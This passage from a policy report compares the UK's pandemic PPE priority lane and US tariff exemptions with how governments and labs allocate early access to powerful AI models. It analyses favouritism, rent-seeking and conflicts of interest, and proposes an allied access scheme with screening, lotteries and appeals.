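| Offers that led to an order (Cabinet Office) | 6% | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The ratio is much lower for offers, probably because suppliers in the lane made more offers each and needed only one to succeed. The lane still did better in all three counts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Percentage of PPE contracts awarded by High Priority Lane status* (2025) attributes 115 of 373 contracts, or about 31%, to the lane, although only about 3% of the suppliers in the auditors' count went through it.

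The Cabinet Office's analysis of about 420 offers in the lane suggests that referrals came from a mix of sources, though the department was defending its own conduct. It could identify the referrer for 305 of the offers, and officials had referred about half of those. Parliamentarians or their offices had referred 115. Of these, 62 came through the health secretary, Matt Hancock, and four peers with public roles in buying equipment. Suppliers with no personal connection to them would naturally have written to them. The other 53 came from MPs and peers with no such role.

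Nobody could identify the referrer for more than a quarter of the offers. The auditors also found that one supplier had entered the lane by mistake. Civil Service World's *PPE suppliers referred by ministers and civil servants marked 'high priority'* named the supplier as PestFix.

### What the gap in success rates proves

Suppose officials had treated every offer identically and bought from every supplier that could deliver. The success rates would have been almost exactly what they were if one in ten of the referred suppliers could deliver, but only one in 140 of those using the web form.

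This is plausible, because anyone could fill in the form. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, the inquiry's findings on procurement, mentions a well-meant offer to hand-knit protective equipment. Large companies often approached a minister directly instead of filling in the form. But the lane also took in suppliers who had complained to someone senior about their treatment elsewhere, which was little indication of the quality of their masks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, quoted by Lo (2021), in *Cross-party report finds politicans’ contacts were favoured for PPE contracts*, could not see why officials had assumed that politicians' leads were more credible.

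How the high priority lane worked is better evidence of unfairness. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that using the lane broke the duty to treat suppliers equally. Blake Morgan's *Use of high priority lane unlawful* explains that entry depended on having contacts, and that the lane was faster and better staffed. The Cabinet Office pointed out that in early April the lane had a backlog and only four core caseworkers, against 55 on the ordinary route. But the ordinary route handled thirty times as many suppliers over the whole period, so the lane probably still had more staff per supplier.

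The judge also assessed the merits of individual offers, which can't be seen from success rates. She found that PestFix and Ayanda, the two companies whose priority treatment was in dispute, had deserved priority because of what they offered. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, quotes her conclusion that they would very likely have won their contracts anyway. This is good evidence about those two companies, but not about the suppliers left out of the priority queue. Such a queue can be unfair even if every company in it deserves its place, because an equally good supplier without contacts could still have been waiting behind thousands of web forms when officials had bought enough.

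### What the inquiry found about waste

In July 2026, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported that she had found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials, but that some suppliers had received favourable treatment. The inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) attributes the lane to "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention" and says it should not be repeated. The inquiry has withheld a chapter about one company, PPE Medpro, until any criminal proceedings are over, so the public account is incomplete.

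Hallett also found that Britain had wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment. Not all of this waste can be attributed to the VIP lane, which accounted for less than a third of the contracts. Officials had bought enough for a worst-case forecast, and only half the predicted cases occurred. The Cabinet Office said that 90% of the stock was fit for use when it arrived. If so, much of the waste was probably usable equipment that nobody needed.

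Fraud was a smaller part of the loss. *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds* (McKeon, 2026) reported a government estimate of £256 million, less than 2% of the spending. This estimate also covers both routes, so it cannot show whether suppliers with connections were worse.

### What carries over to AI models

Access to models is urgent for some of the same reasons as access to protective equipment. A month's delay can leave a hospital exposed, and partners in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview had only a 13-day head start. The UK government's *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report* put the minimum time for any competition at 25 days. Officials allocating early access may have good reason to skip a competition, but they still have time to record who proposed each organisation and why they accepted or refused it. British officials often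 failed to do this during the pandemic. Auditors found gaps in the reasons for choosing suppliers, and the government published only a quarter of its larger contracts within its own 90-day target. The White House has at least kept the messages in which it cleared partners, though it refuses to release them.

The lane is the closest parallel to how partners seem to reach the White House list, through the customer lists of leading AI developers. In both cases officials take a familiar name as a sign of quality. The developers have better reason to do this than British ministers did, since a company that has sold software to a bank for two years knows something about the bank's security team. But a hospital with no account at a leading lab is worse off than a mask supplier without contacts, because the supplier could at least apply by filling in a form.

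The tariff case shows that official discretion carries risks even when the process is public. USTR had published criteria, and outsiders could look up the requests and results, yet donations still predicted who won exemptions. Researchers could find this pattern because the records were public. The public has neither the criteria nor the names for the White House programme.

Even with the names, the same method might miss favouritism because there are so few recipients. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 applications from each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 14.6% to 18.5%, and only about 20 companies took part in the GPT-5.6 preview. A couple of hundred applicants would be enough to detect a gap as wide as Britain's, but to find subtler favouritism, an auditor would have to read the individual files, as the High Court judge did.

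Firms also have more reason to seek early access as a private favour, because it helps only the organisation on the list, while a tariff exemption helped every importer of the same product. Britain bought the pandemic equipment for its own hospitals, so it soon learned whether the gowns were any good. Officials who refuse a hospital access to a model, however, may never find out that the model could have prevented an attack.

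The risk of misuse is the difference from these precedents that best justifies selective access to advanced AI. A bad mask supplier could waste money and endanger staff, but a careless or dishonest user of a hacking model could harm people who had no part in the arrangement. Officials therefore have a stronger reason to prefer organisations they know and to keep some names secret. This would not justify preferring donors, because a company's political donations do not show whether it can protect a model from theft.

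Neither precedent proves that anyone has given out model access as a favour. The tariff study covers this president's first administration, so it gives some reason to distrust unsupervised choices under him, but the officials and the benefit were different. The steel exemptions are a reason not to assume favouritism, because Commerce handled requests and objections publicly and researchers found no sign that donations affected its decisions. When the same department decided in June 2026 which American organisations could resume using Mythos 5, it published neither the list nor its reasons.

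## What pushes governments towards favouring firms

American trade officials and British health officials worked under different laws and gave out different benefits, yet firms with connections did better with both. This suggests that the cause is partly incentives that would also affect AI access, whoever is in office. The table compares all seven cases on the same five questions.

| Case | Who decides? | For what stated purpose? | By what published criteria? | Who is left out? | What recourse do they have? |
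|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company partner lists | The developer, later with government clearance | Repairing software before attackers strike | Partial, with undisclosed suitability checks | Small operators, unless chosen | Reapplying to the same company, if it allows that |
| June export order | The commerce secretary | National security | None | Foreigners in law, everyone in practice | A licence request to the same department, or a lawsuit |
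| White House trusted partners | Labs apparently propose, officials clear | Securing infrastructure and "secure innovation" | None | Organisations with no account at a leading lab | None announced |
| Allied negotiations | American officials and developers | Allied security and trust in American products | None | Foreign users without a sponsor | Diplomacy |
| Export packages and government deals | The commerce secretary, or the agency that buys | Exports, influence and cheap tools for officials | Published for packages, without fixed scoring | Small suppliers and most foreign developers | Revising a package and reapplying |
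| Rule-based public access | The EU's AI Office; American research reviewers | Checking models; research and teaching | Published, with some discretion | People who want a frontier model for their own work | Courts for developers, later rounds for researchers |
| Tariff exemptions and pandemic contracts | Trade officials; health officials | Relief from tariffs; urgent equipment | Published for tariffs, personal referral for the British lane | Firms without contacts | In Britain, a court case after the contracts were signed |

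Early use of the best models is the access firms want most, and it has the fewest published criteria. An innocent explanation is that these models are new and dangerous, and officials have had little time to write rules. But officials also gain more from having discretion when the access they grant is valuable.

### What firms will spend for a place

A rent is the extra profit a firm earns because a rule or an official keeps others out. The economist Anne Krueger showed in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that competition for rents can waste a lot of money. In India and Turkey in the 1960s, a company with an import licence could buy foreign goods cheaply and sell them at home for much more. Krueger estimated that rents equalled 7.3% of India's national income, and that rents from import licences alone equalled about 15% of Turkey's. Where officials gave out licences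 in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need so that they would qualify.

Partner lists could have a similar effect. If officials choose from leading labs' customers, a bank that wants early access has a reason to become a customer even if it has little use for the labs' current products. The lab would gain from these sales and so have less reason to ask the government for an open application process. Nobody has documented a purchase made for this reason.

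Another economist, Gordon Tullock, worked out how much firms would spend in such a competition. Suppose n equal firms want one place on a list, which is worth V to the winner, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect a profit of:

V·x/(x + Y) − x

It keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected prize by exactly one dollar, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the firms are equal, Y is (n − 1)x. This gives:

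Spending by each firm = V(n − 1)/n²

Total spending = V(n − 1)/n

If 20 firms compete for a place worth $10 million, each spends $475,000, for a total of $9.5 million. Each firm has a one-in-twenty chance of winning, which is worth $500,000 on average, so it expects to gain only $25,000. With two firms, the total would be $5 million. More competitors usually help customers, but here they mostly increase wasteful spending.

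Spending falls if officials give lobbying less weight. A common version of the model raises each firm's spending to a power, r, before calculating its chance of winning, which multiplies the spending figures by r. If r is 0.2, a firm that spends twice as much as a rival is about 15% more likely to win than that rival, and total spending drops to $1.9 million. Clear criteria should lower r because they leave lobbyists less to influence.

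Real firms seem to spend much less than the basic model predicts. In the tariff study, for example, donations were tiny compared with the value of an exemption. Perhaps r is usually small, or perhaps firms gain influence through personal contacts, such as former colleagues in government, rather than through money. Some lobbying also gives officials useful information. An official may not know which hospitals rely on a small vendor's software until the vendor's lobbyist tells her.

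### Why the losers seldom object

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out their competitors. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. A rule that takes $100 million from 100 million customers costs each of them a dollar, which is hardly worth complaining about, but the firm that receives the money will pay lobbyists to keep the rule. A rural hospital's patients are even less likely to complain about a partner list that leaves the hospital out, because most will never know that it could have used a better model.

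The AI industry has not behaved quite as Stigler would expect. This spring Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, floated licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. Licensing could have protected existing firms from newcomers, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that tech companies pushed back, as did other parts of the White House.

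The industry got a weaker executive order. President Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). But the change from a 90-day review to a 30-day one was a smaller concession than it sounds, because the May draft had already described the review as voluntary (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order also kept classified government review, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

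Stigler's theory fits the choice of partners better than it fits the review of models. The leading labs opposed having to be licensed, but they supply the lists from which officials apparently choose users.

### Leaders who depend on few supporters

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward the coalition with private benefits or provide public goods that help everyone.

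A leader with $100 million to spend could buy the loyalty of a coalition of 100 people with $1 million each. The same money split among 50 million voters would come to $2 each, so the leader would do better to spend it on something they can all use, such as safer hospitals.

Democratic leaders should therefore have good reason to use model access to benefit the public, but a large coalition restrains a leader only on matters its members notice. Few voters could name a company in the GPT-5.6 preview, while the firms that wanted a place followed it closely. On a question this obscure, a politician may need to please only a small group of donors and executives. This argument goes beyond the original theory, whose evidence is disputed. In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the theory's main statistical results did not hold up once the tests controlled properly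 for democracy.

The theory may also help explain the choice of partner countries. In later work on foreign aid, Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued that democracies can buy policy concessions with less aid from rulers who depend on few supporters, because those rulers have fewer people to compensate at home. An emir can promise investment without first persuading a parliament. The European Commission, by contrast, missed the signing of the San Francisco Declaration while EU member states were still coordinating. But being easier to deal with did not protect the Emirates in June, when the Commerce Department cut them off along with everyone else.

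### AI companies' political spending in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they do not show how much was spent on access to AI.

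The industry spends far more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit if they act independently of candidates, and to groups that do not disclose their donors.

Groups with opposing aims spent much of this money. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

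The super PACs' money is weak evidence of patronage in model access, because it went into races for Congress, and Congress does not choose trusted partners. Donations to the president are more relevant. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group, says the AI industry was among the interests that gave millions to Trump's second inauguration, and it calls his fundraising an open invitation to corporate bribery. In the tariff study, however, donors to his first inauguration did no better than other firms.

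The published figures also mostly cover spending by developers, whereas the organisations competing for early access are banks, security vendors and other would-be users. Studying favouritism on the partner list would require those organisations' donations and lobbying records.

### Shares, investments and jobs

The US government could soon have a direct financial interest in the labs it supervises. It already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026).

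Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, so a 5% government stake would be worth about $50 billion. If clearing a model early raised the company's value by 1%, the government would gain $500 million on paper. A stake would serve a respectable purpose by giving the public a share of the profits from AI. But a government that owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would profit from treating OpenAI better. If it owned an equal share of every leading lab, it would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers and open models.

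Some officials have also had personal financial interests in AI. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in government, says Sacks disclosed 449 AI investments while serving as White House AI adviser. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him money. NPR (2025) also reported him saying that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments.

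Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, led the public campaign to punish Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*, citing The Lever, reported that when he took office he declared between $2 million and $10 million of stock in Perplexity, an Anthropic rival. He also owned shares in xAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, on 18 December 2025 he received an official certificate for selling them, and four days later the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI. He still owned the shares at that point and later sold them for $24 million. The ethics rules required him to sell, and the dates do not show that he influenced the agreement.

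An investment account in Trump's own name made 3,642 trades in the first three months of 2026, as Roytburg (2026) found in *How Trump’s ‘unusual’ brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*. It bought shares in Nvidia and Broadcom and sold between $5 million and $25 million of shares in each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The Trump Organization says that outside institutions make every investment decision and that the president's family plays no part. Even if that is true, Trump can read the trades in the published filing, and his decisions affect the companies listed there. The filing does not show that he has made any decision to benefit these investments.

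The prospect of a job at an AI lab can influence officials without anyone offering a bribe. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned as army secretary, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). An official who hopes for a similar job has a reason not to annoy the labs.

People move the other way too, and under both parties. In April the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a senior Biden adviser had brought in staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Some of this is hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do learned about them at a lab or with a lab's money. A government that refused to hire them would be worse at judging which models are dangerous.

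### Labs that bargain one at a time

Governments can also put pressure on firms. RUSI argues that without a shared standard for access, each lab negotiates alone and officials can influence the terms one company at a time. A lab that has just been through something like the supply-chain-risk dispute has little power to refuse, and one that cooperates may win contracts and an advantage over its rivals. All the labs might prefer to choose their own customers, but each has a reason to give way before its competitors do.

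A common standard would let a lab reject an unusual demand by pointing to terms that every other lab had accepted. Stigler would probably have asked who wrote the standard, since the leading labs could easily agree on rules that suit them better than anyone else.

In October Michael said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said that before the June order, Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a way around its safeguards, and that it was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael is not a neutral witness, but his account supports Sacks's claim that officials asked first. It also suggests that they left almost no time to settle the technical argument.

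The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael promised to use export controls against companies that do not cooperate with the government. A lab can avoid controls based on how dangerous a model is by making the model safer, but to avoid controls based on cooperation it has to please officials, perhaps on matters that have nothing to do with safety.

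Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned about this when Trump signed the executive order in June. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* quotes his concern about "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". He attributed this risk to the unclear definition of a covered model and the government's role in choosing trusted partners. In a fuller statement in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

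His warning applies to users as well as developers. Officials could refuse a bank access because its chief executive had criticised the president. They would not need to issue a public order, and the bank might never learn the reason.

### How an honest official could make the same choices

Suppose an official has to decide whether a little-known security firm can use a powerful hacking model. If she approves the firm and criminals get access to the model through it, investigators will ask who approved it. If she refuses and criminals break into a hospital that the firm would have protected, nobody is likely to connect the attack to her refusal. It is therefore safer for her to choose companies her superiors have heard of, and her choices will look much like favouritism even if she didn't intend to favour anyone.

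Vetting also takes time. If each organisation needs 40 hours of work, ten officials can check 20 organisations in two weeks but would need almost four years to check 2,000. OpenAI approved that many by September with the help of automated checks, so a government could vet faster, though perhaps not in its first month. Large operators may also be the right first users, as many of Glasswing's launch partners were.

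Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* explains why a government might want control. A company that can suspend an important service during a crisis has power over an elected government, and nobody voted to give it that power. This is a good reason for the state to have the final decision on a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason for officials to choose individual customers in secret.

The danger justifies some haste. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes defence against AI-enabled attacks as a national security priority. It also says experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have abilities like those of Mythos. Restricting access to give defenders a short head start therefore makes sense, but only until attackers have an equivalent model.

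### Telling caution from favouritism

Either caution or favouritism could produce an access list full of large companies, so an auditor would have to look for cases where the two lead to different decisions.

| What to compare | If officials are being cautious | If officials are playing favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar applicants, one accepted and one refused | They differ in security or in how many people they protect | They differ in donations, contacts or past criticism |
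| Two models with similar test results | Both face similar limits | The limits depend on the developer's relations with officials |
| A partner that quarrels with the administration | It keeps its place unless its security gets worse | It loses its place with no new security finding |
| A restricted model that public models have matched | The limits end | The limits continue for firms out of favour |

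Large firms tend to have better security teams and also to donate more to politics, so finding many donors on a list of approved firms is weak evidence of favouritism. An auditor can learn more by comparing two regional banks with similar security, only one of which donated. The auditor should also check dates. If a partner lost its place a week after suing the government, the auditor should ask what officials had learned about its security in that week.

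Some bad decisions have no political motive. For example, officials may keep a limit in place because nobody has got round to reviewing it. Signs of favouritism are more convincing when several appear together, and when the officials' written reasons do not match what they knew at the time.

### What holds favouritism back

Public anger about AI puts little pressure on the officials who draw up a partner list, because people cannot see who is missing from it. Data centres are more visible, and people may blame them for their electricity bills. In South Carolina's Senate race, voters defeated the Republican Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline", although two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting her. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election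 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Courts can punish favouritism and retaliation, but only if someone has the standing and evidence to sue, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute. A hospital that does not know why officials passed it over lacks both.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can read files that outsiders cannot. *Letter from Warren, Lawmakers to 16 Inspectors General on Lobbyists* raised concerns about officials who may have worked on matters involving their former clients, and said that Trump had appointed or nominated at least 21 former lobbyists to senior posts. But inspectors general are less independent than they look, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in the first week of his second term.

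Competition between labs probably does more to limit favouritism from day to day. A lab loses sales when officials refuse its customers, and it knows which of the customers it proposed were cleared. It can complain on a customer's behalf, unless it is too worried about how officials will treat its next model.

Open-weight models also help by making a place on the list less valuable. If a good open model cut the value of early access from $10 million to $1 million, Tullock's 20 firms would together spend $950,000 on lobbying instead of $9.5 million. Officials would also have less to offer a friend or withhold from a critic. The effect is weakest in cyber defence, where even a small lead over attackers can be very valuable.

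## How an allied access scheme could be built and checked

Researchers proposed ways to share out access to powerful AI models years before governments began approving recipients. Most proposals cover only part of the problem. For example, a proposal may explain how to control a model's use without saying who should get it, or rank users without giving refused applicants a way to complain. Governments could combine the proposals into a single procedure that applicants can understand and auditors can check.

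### What each proposal would change

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, compares access through a developer-controlled interface to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Some controls are built into the software, and others are rules about customers. For example, a developer that did not want its model to diagnose patients could refuse customers who planned to use it that way, instead of removing medical material from the training data.

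Frontier labs have largely adopted the technical half of this idea but have done less about who makes the rules. Shevlane expected critics to object that structured access concentrates power in the developers, and he suggested that governments or independent civil society bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities. He also imagined a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to make consistent decisions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) similarly calls for standard protocols and suggests that NAIRR, the American research-computing programme, could set them. Under either arrangement, the labs' sales staff would no longer choose the users. But central control makes it easy to cut users off suddenly, as foreign users found in June.

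Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) coined the term "differential access" for arrangements that give cyber defenders better AI than attackers have. In 2025 they recommended small coalitions between developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which joined Project Glasswing a year later. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that such coalitions give only temporary protection. They estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, so that protection would not last long. They want governments to pay for tools suited to hospitals, ports and utilities, and for engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health-research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, and one team is building digital copies of hospital networks to test them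 on.

Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the federal government to negotiate agreements with developers that cover future models as well as current ones. A water company would then keep its access when a new model replaced the one it had learned to use. They also warn against relying on the most expensive models, since Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. These measures would help a rural hospital more than simply being on a partner list. But officials would still be free to choose who benefits, and the memo proposes no right of appeal.

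A much older legal remedy for suppliers that favour some customers is to make them serve nearly everyone on similar terms and publish their prices, as railways and telephone companies had to. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose similar duties for chipmakers, cloud companies and the developers of large models. A lab would then need a reason to refuse a customer, whereas today the customer has to persuade the lab to accept it. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that regulators find these duties hard to enforce, partly because a business may be afraid to report a supplier it depends on. For the cloud, they prefer a simpler rule that would keep companies that sell computing power out of the businesses built on it. That might force Amazon and Google to choose between selling cloud services and investing in Anthropic.

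A non-discrimination rule works best when the supplier can serve everyone. If 600 safe organisations want 120 places, the rule does not determine which of them should get one, and raising the price would give the places to the richest.

Belfield (2024) goes furthest, proposing in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies and share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. People in member countries could use the models through one central service. Alternatively, the partnership could send a trained model to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would run it under heavy security for local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to national power stations. Local copies would have protected allies best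 in June, because a French operator could have kept its own copy running. However, each additional copy also gives thieves another target.

Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions in an allied project and to notify or consult the other members, who could protest or leave. He ranks such a project above private and national ones on five of seven qualities, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. Nothing in 2026 suggests he was too pessimistic about this. He also accepts that the project could reduce the number of frontier developers from perhaps four to one.

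*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that that kind of concentration could let a few officials or executives with exclusive access to very capable systems gain so much power that nobody could stop them. It recommends sharing such systems with several independent parties. Belfield thinks a joint project would reduce the danger, because the US government would have to explain its actions to its partners. Even if a coup seems far-fetched, the warning supports a modest rule that a head of government's own staff should never be the only public officials with access to the strongest model.

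### From application to shortlist

Suppose ten allied governments have 120 places to give out. Each place lets an organisation use a new hacking model for 90 days, with fewer safeguards than the public version has. Of the 600 organisations that apply, 100 run hospitals, power grids, water systems and similar services, and the rest are mostly security firms, software companies and researchers. The figures are made up, but large enough to show where a procedure could go wrong.

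Most AI does not need such an elaborate scheme. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes narrowing access only as models become more capable and dangerous, and vetting organisations and their purposes only for frontier models. A clinic that wants help with its letters should be able to buy an ordinary model without official vetting.

The governments first publish a goal specific enough that people can check whether an allocation meets it. The goal might be to find and repair, within 90 days, flaws that could interrupt care, power, water or payments for at least 100,000 people. The governments also announce how they will divide the places, with 70 for operators of essential services and 50 for everyone else. They must announce this split before they see the applications, or they could choose one that admits applicants they favor.

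Officials then screen every applicant for security. They check who owns it, whether a hostile government could force it to hand over access, and whether it can protect its accounts and keep records of their use. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, recommends verified, logged and auditable access for American defenders, and the same standard would suit allies. The screen should be pass or fail, because if officials scored security and admitted the highest scorers, the largest firms would take nearly every place.

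Open applications attract strangers, some of whom might misuse the model, but officials can refuse anyone who fails the screen and leave places empty if too few applicants pass. They can also limit each recipient's access. RUSI recommends the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives people only the access their task requires. A hospital whose contractor runs the model, for example, needs no access of its own. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that managed access works only if the developer, its contractors and every partner can keep the model secure, so the screen should cover the hospital's contractor too.

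In the example, 84 of the operators and 400 of the other applicants pass.

### Ranking applicants and drawing lots

Safe applicants still outnumber places, so officials have to rank them by public benefit. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest prioritising either by reach, which favours cloud and security companies that protect many customers at once, or by the consequences of a failure, which favours power and water. They consider the American category of critical infrastructure too broad to be useful, since it includes shopping malls. They would also take into account how long a service takes to recover, since a well-protected electricity grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

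Ranking by importance alone would still favour a large bank over a small hospital, so the ranking should also account for how much difference access would make. Suppose the bank serves 10 million people, and the model would cut its yearly risk of a serious breach from 2% to 1.8%. A contractor looks after small hospitals that serve 4 million patients in total, and the model would cut the hospitals' yearly risk from 10% to 7%. Multiplying the number of people by the fall in risk gives 20,000 for the bank and 120,000 for the contractor.

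Nobody can estimate such risks to a fraction of a percentage point, so officials should sort applicants into a few broad bands rather than rank them individually. Suppose 50 operators fall into the top band and the other 34 into the second. The 50 all get places, and the 34 compete for the remaining 20 of the 70 places.

An official who has to choose 20 of 34 roughly equal applicants will tend to pick the names she knows, so the scheme should draw lots. The British Academy already does this with equally good applications for small research grants. In Tullock's model of lobbying, a draw removes the influence of spending among the applicants in it. Firms would still lobby to get into a higher band, so officials have to write down their reasons for each banding. To prevent a rigged draw, they could publish a number for each applicant, then order the numbers by applying a formula announced beforehand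 to the next national lottery result.

Some places should go to public bodies and small operators even when larger firms rank equally well. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Suppose the governments reserve 30 of the operators' 70 places for public bodies and small operators. Eighteen of these applicants get places through the top band, which leaves 12 reserved places. The second band contains 24 more public bodies and small operators, along with ten large firms. A first draw gives places to 12 of the 24, and a second draw fills the last eight places from the 22 applicants who remain. A small operator in this band then has about a 68% chance of getting in, and a large firm about 36%. Voters could see the size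 of this preference and judge whether it is too strong or too weak.

A reserved place should come with money for a contractor, because many of these operators could not use the model otherwise. To apply the warning about exclusive access, a few of the 50 other places should go to public bodies that do not answer to a head of government, such as a parliament's security staff or a national audit office.

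Publishing criteria encourages applicants to game them, as Krueger found with import licences. Here, a large company might set up a small subsidiary to claim a reserved place, or count every visitor to its website as a person it protects. Officials can treat all companies under one owner as a single applicant, take customer numbers from existing public records, and cancel a grant if the applicant lied. They need to tell applicants what evidence to send, but they do not have to publish how they test it, such as how they detect a forged identity, because that would help only fraudsters.

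### Reasons, appeals and end dates

The governments publish who received access and why. They can withhold the names until the grants end, to avoid helping thieves, but immediately publish the number of approvals and refusals in each sector and the general reasons for them. Auditors can see everything from the start. On classified decisions, RUSI similarly argues that governments should publish at least part of the framework even where national security is involved. The files should also include any informal demands by officials, which the five senators asked about in August.

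A refused applicant immediately receives the reasons for its refusal and can appeal to people who took no part in the decision. A six-month appeal would be useless for a 90-day grant, so a small panel could decide from the documents within five working days. Officials would have to hold back a few of the 120 places until the panel finished, so that there were places left for applicants who won their appeals.

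Every grant would end on its stated date, or sooner if models on public sale catch up. A recipient that wants to continue would report what it has repaired and apply again alongside everyone else. This would prevent a repeat of what happened with Glasswing, whose members moved into Anthropic's top tier without the review that newcomers face.

Governments can do the slow steps before they know which model comes next, by screening and banding applicants throughout the year and keeping a list of those who pass. When a developer announces a model, governments need only confirm the purpose, check that nothing important has changed and hold the draw. That might take two or three days, which would fit within a head start like the GPT-5.6 preview, which lasted 13 days. Agreeing the rules beforehand would take much longer. RUSI accepts that standards bodies move slowly, and suggests starting with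 minimum disclosure rules, shared definitions and published criteria, with formal standards to follow.

### What companies could still decide

Labs could object that they have a right to choose their customers, and in the United States they largely do. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a Supreme Court ruling that AT&T had no duty to sell wholesale internet connections to its rivals. In another case, the court worried that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage might discourage investment. The two lawyers think these doctrines serve the public badly in AI, but a scheme that depended on overturning them would be delayed for a long time.

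Governments could instead buy the places. Split evenly, Glasswing's launch credits came to at most $2 million per member. At that price, 120 places would cost $240 million, or $24 million for each of ten governments. The governments would then decide who got the places. The lab could still choose its own testers and its early customers for other products. If it thought one of the scheme's recipients was dangerous, it could object in writing, and the appeal panel would decide.

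If a lab refused to sell, the governments would need a law. It would be unfair for them to approve or block a lab's customers in private and call the result a commercial choice. When officials decide who gets access, they owe applicants criteria and reasons, even if the lab makes the sale.

### Sharing the work of vetting

Vetting takes so much time that ten governments should not all vet the same applicants. If each government spent 40 hours on each of 600 applicants, together they would spend 240,000 hours. If each vetted only the 60 applicants from its own country and accepted the others' results, the total would fall to 24,000 hours.

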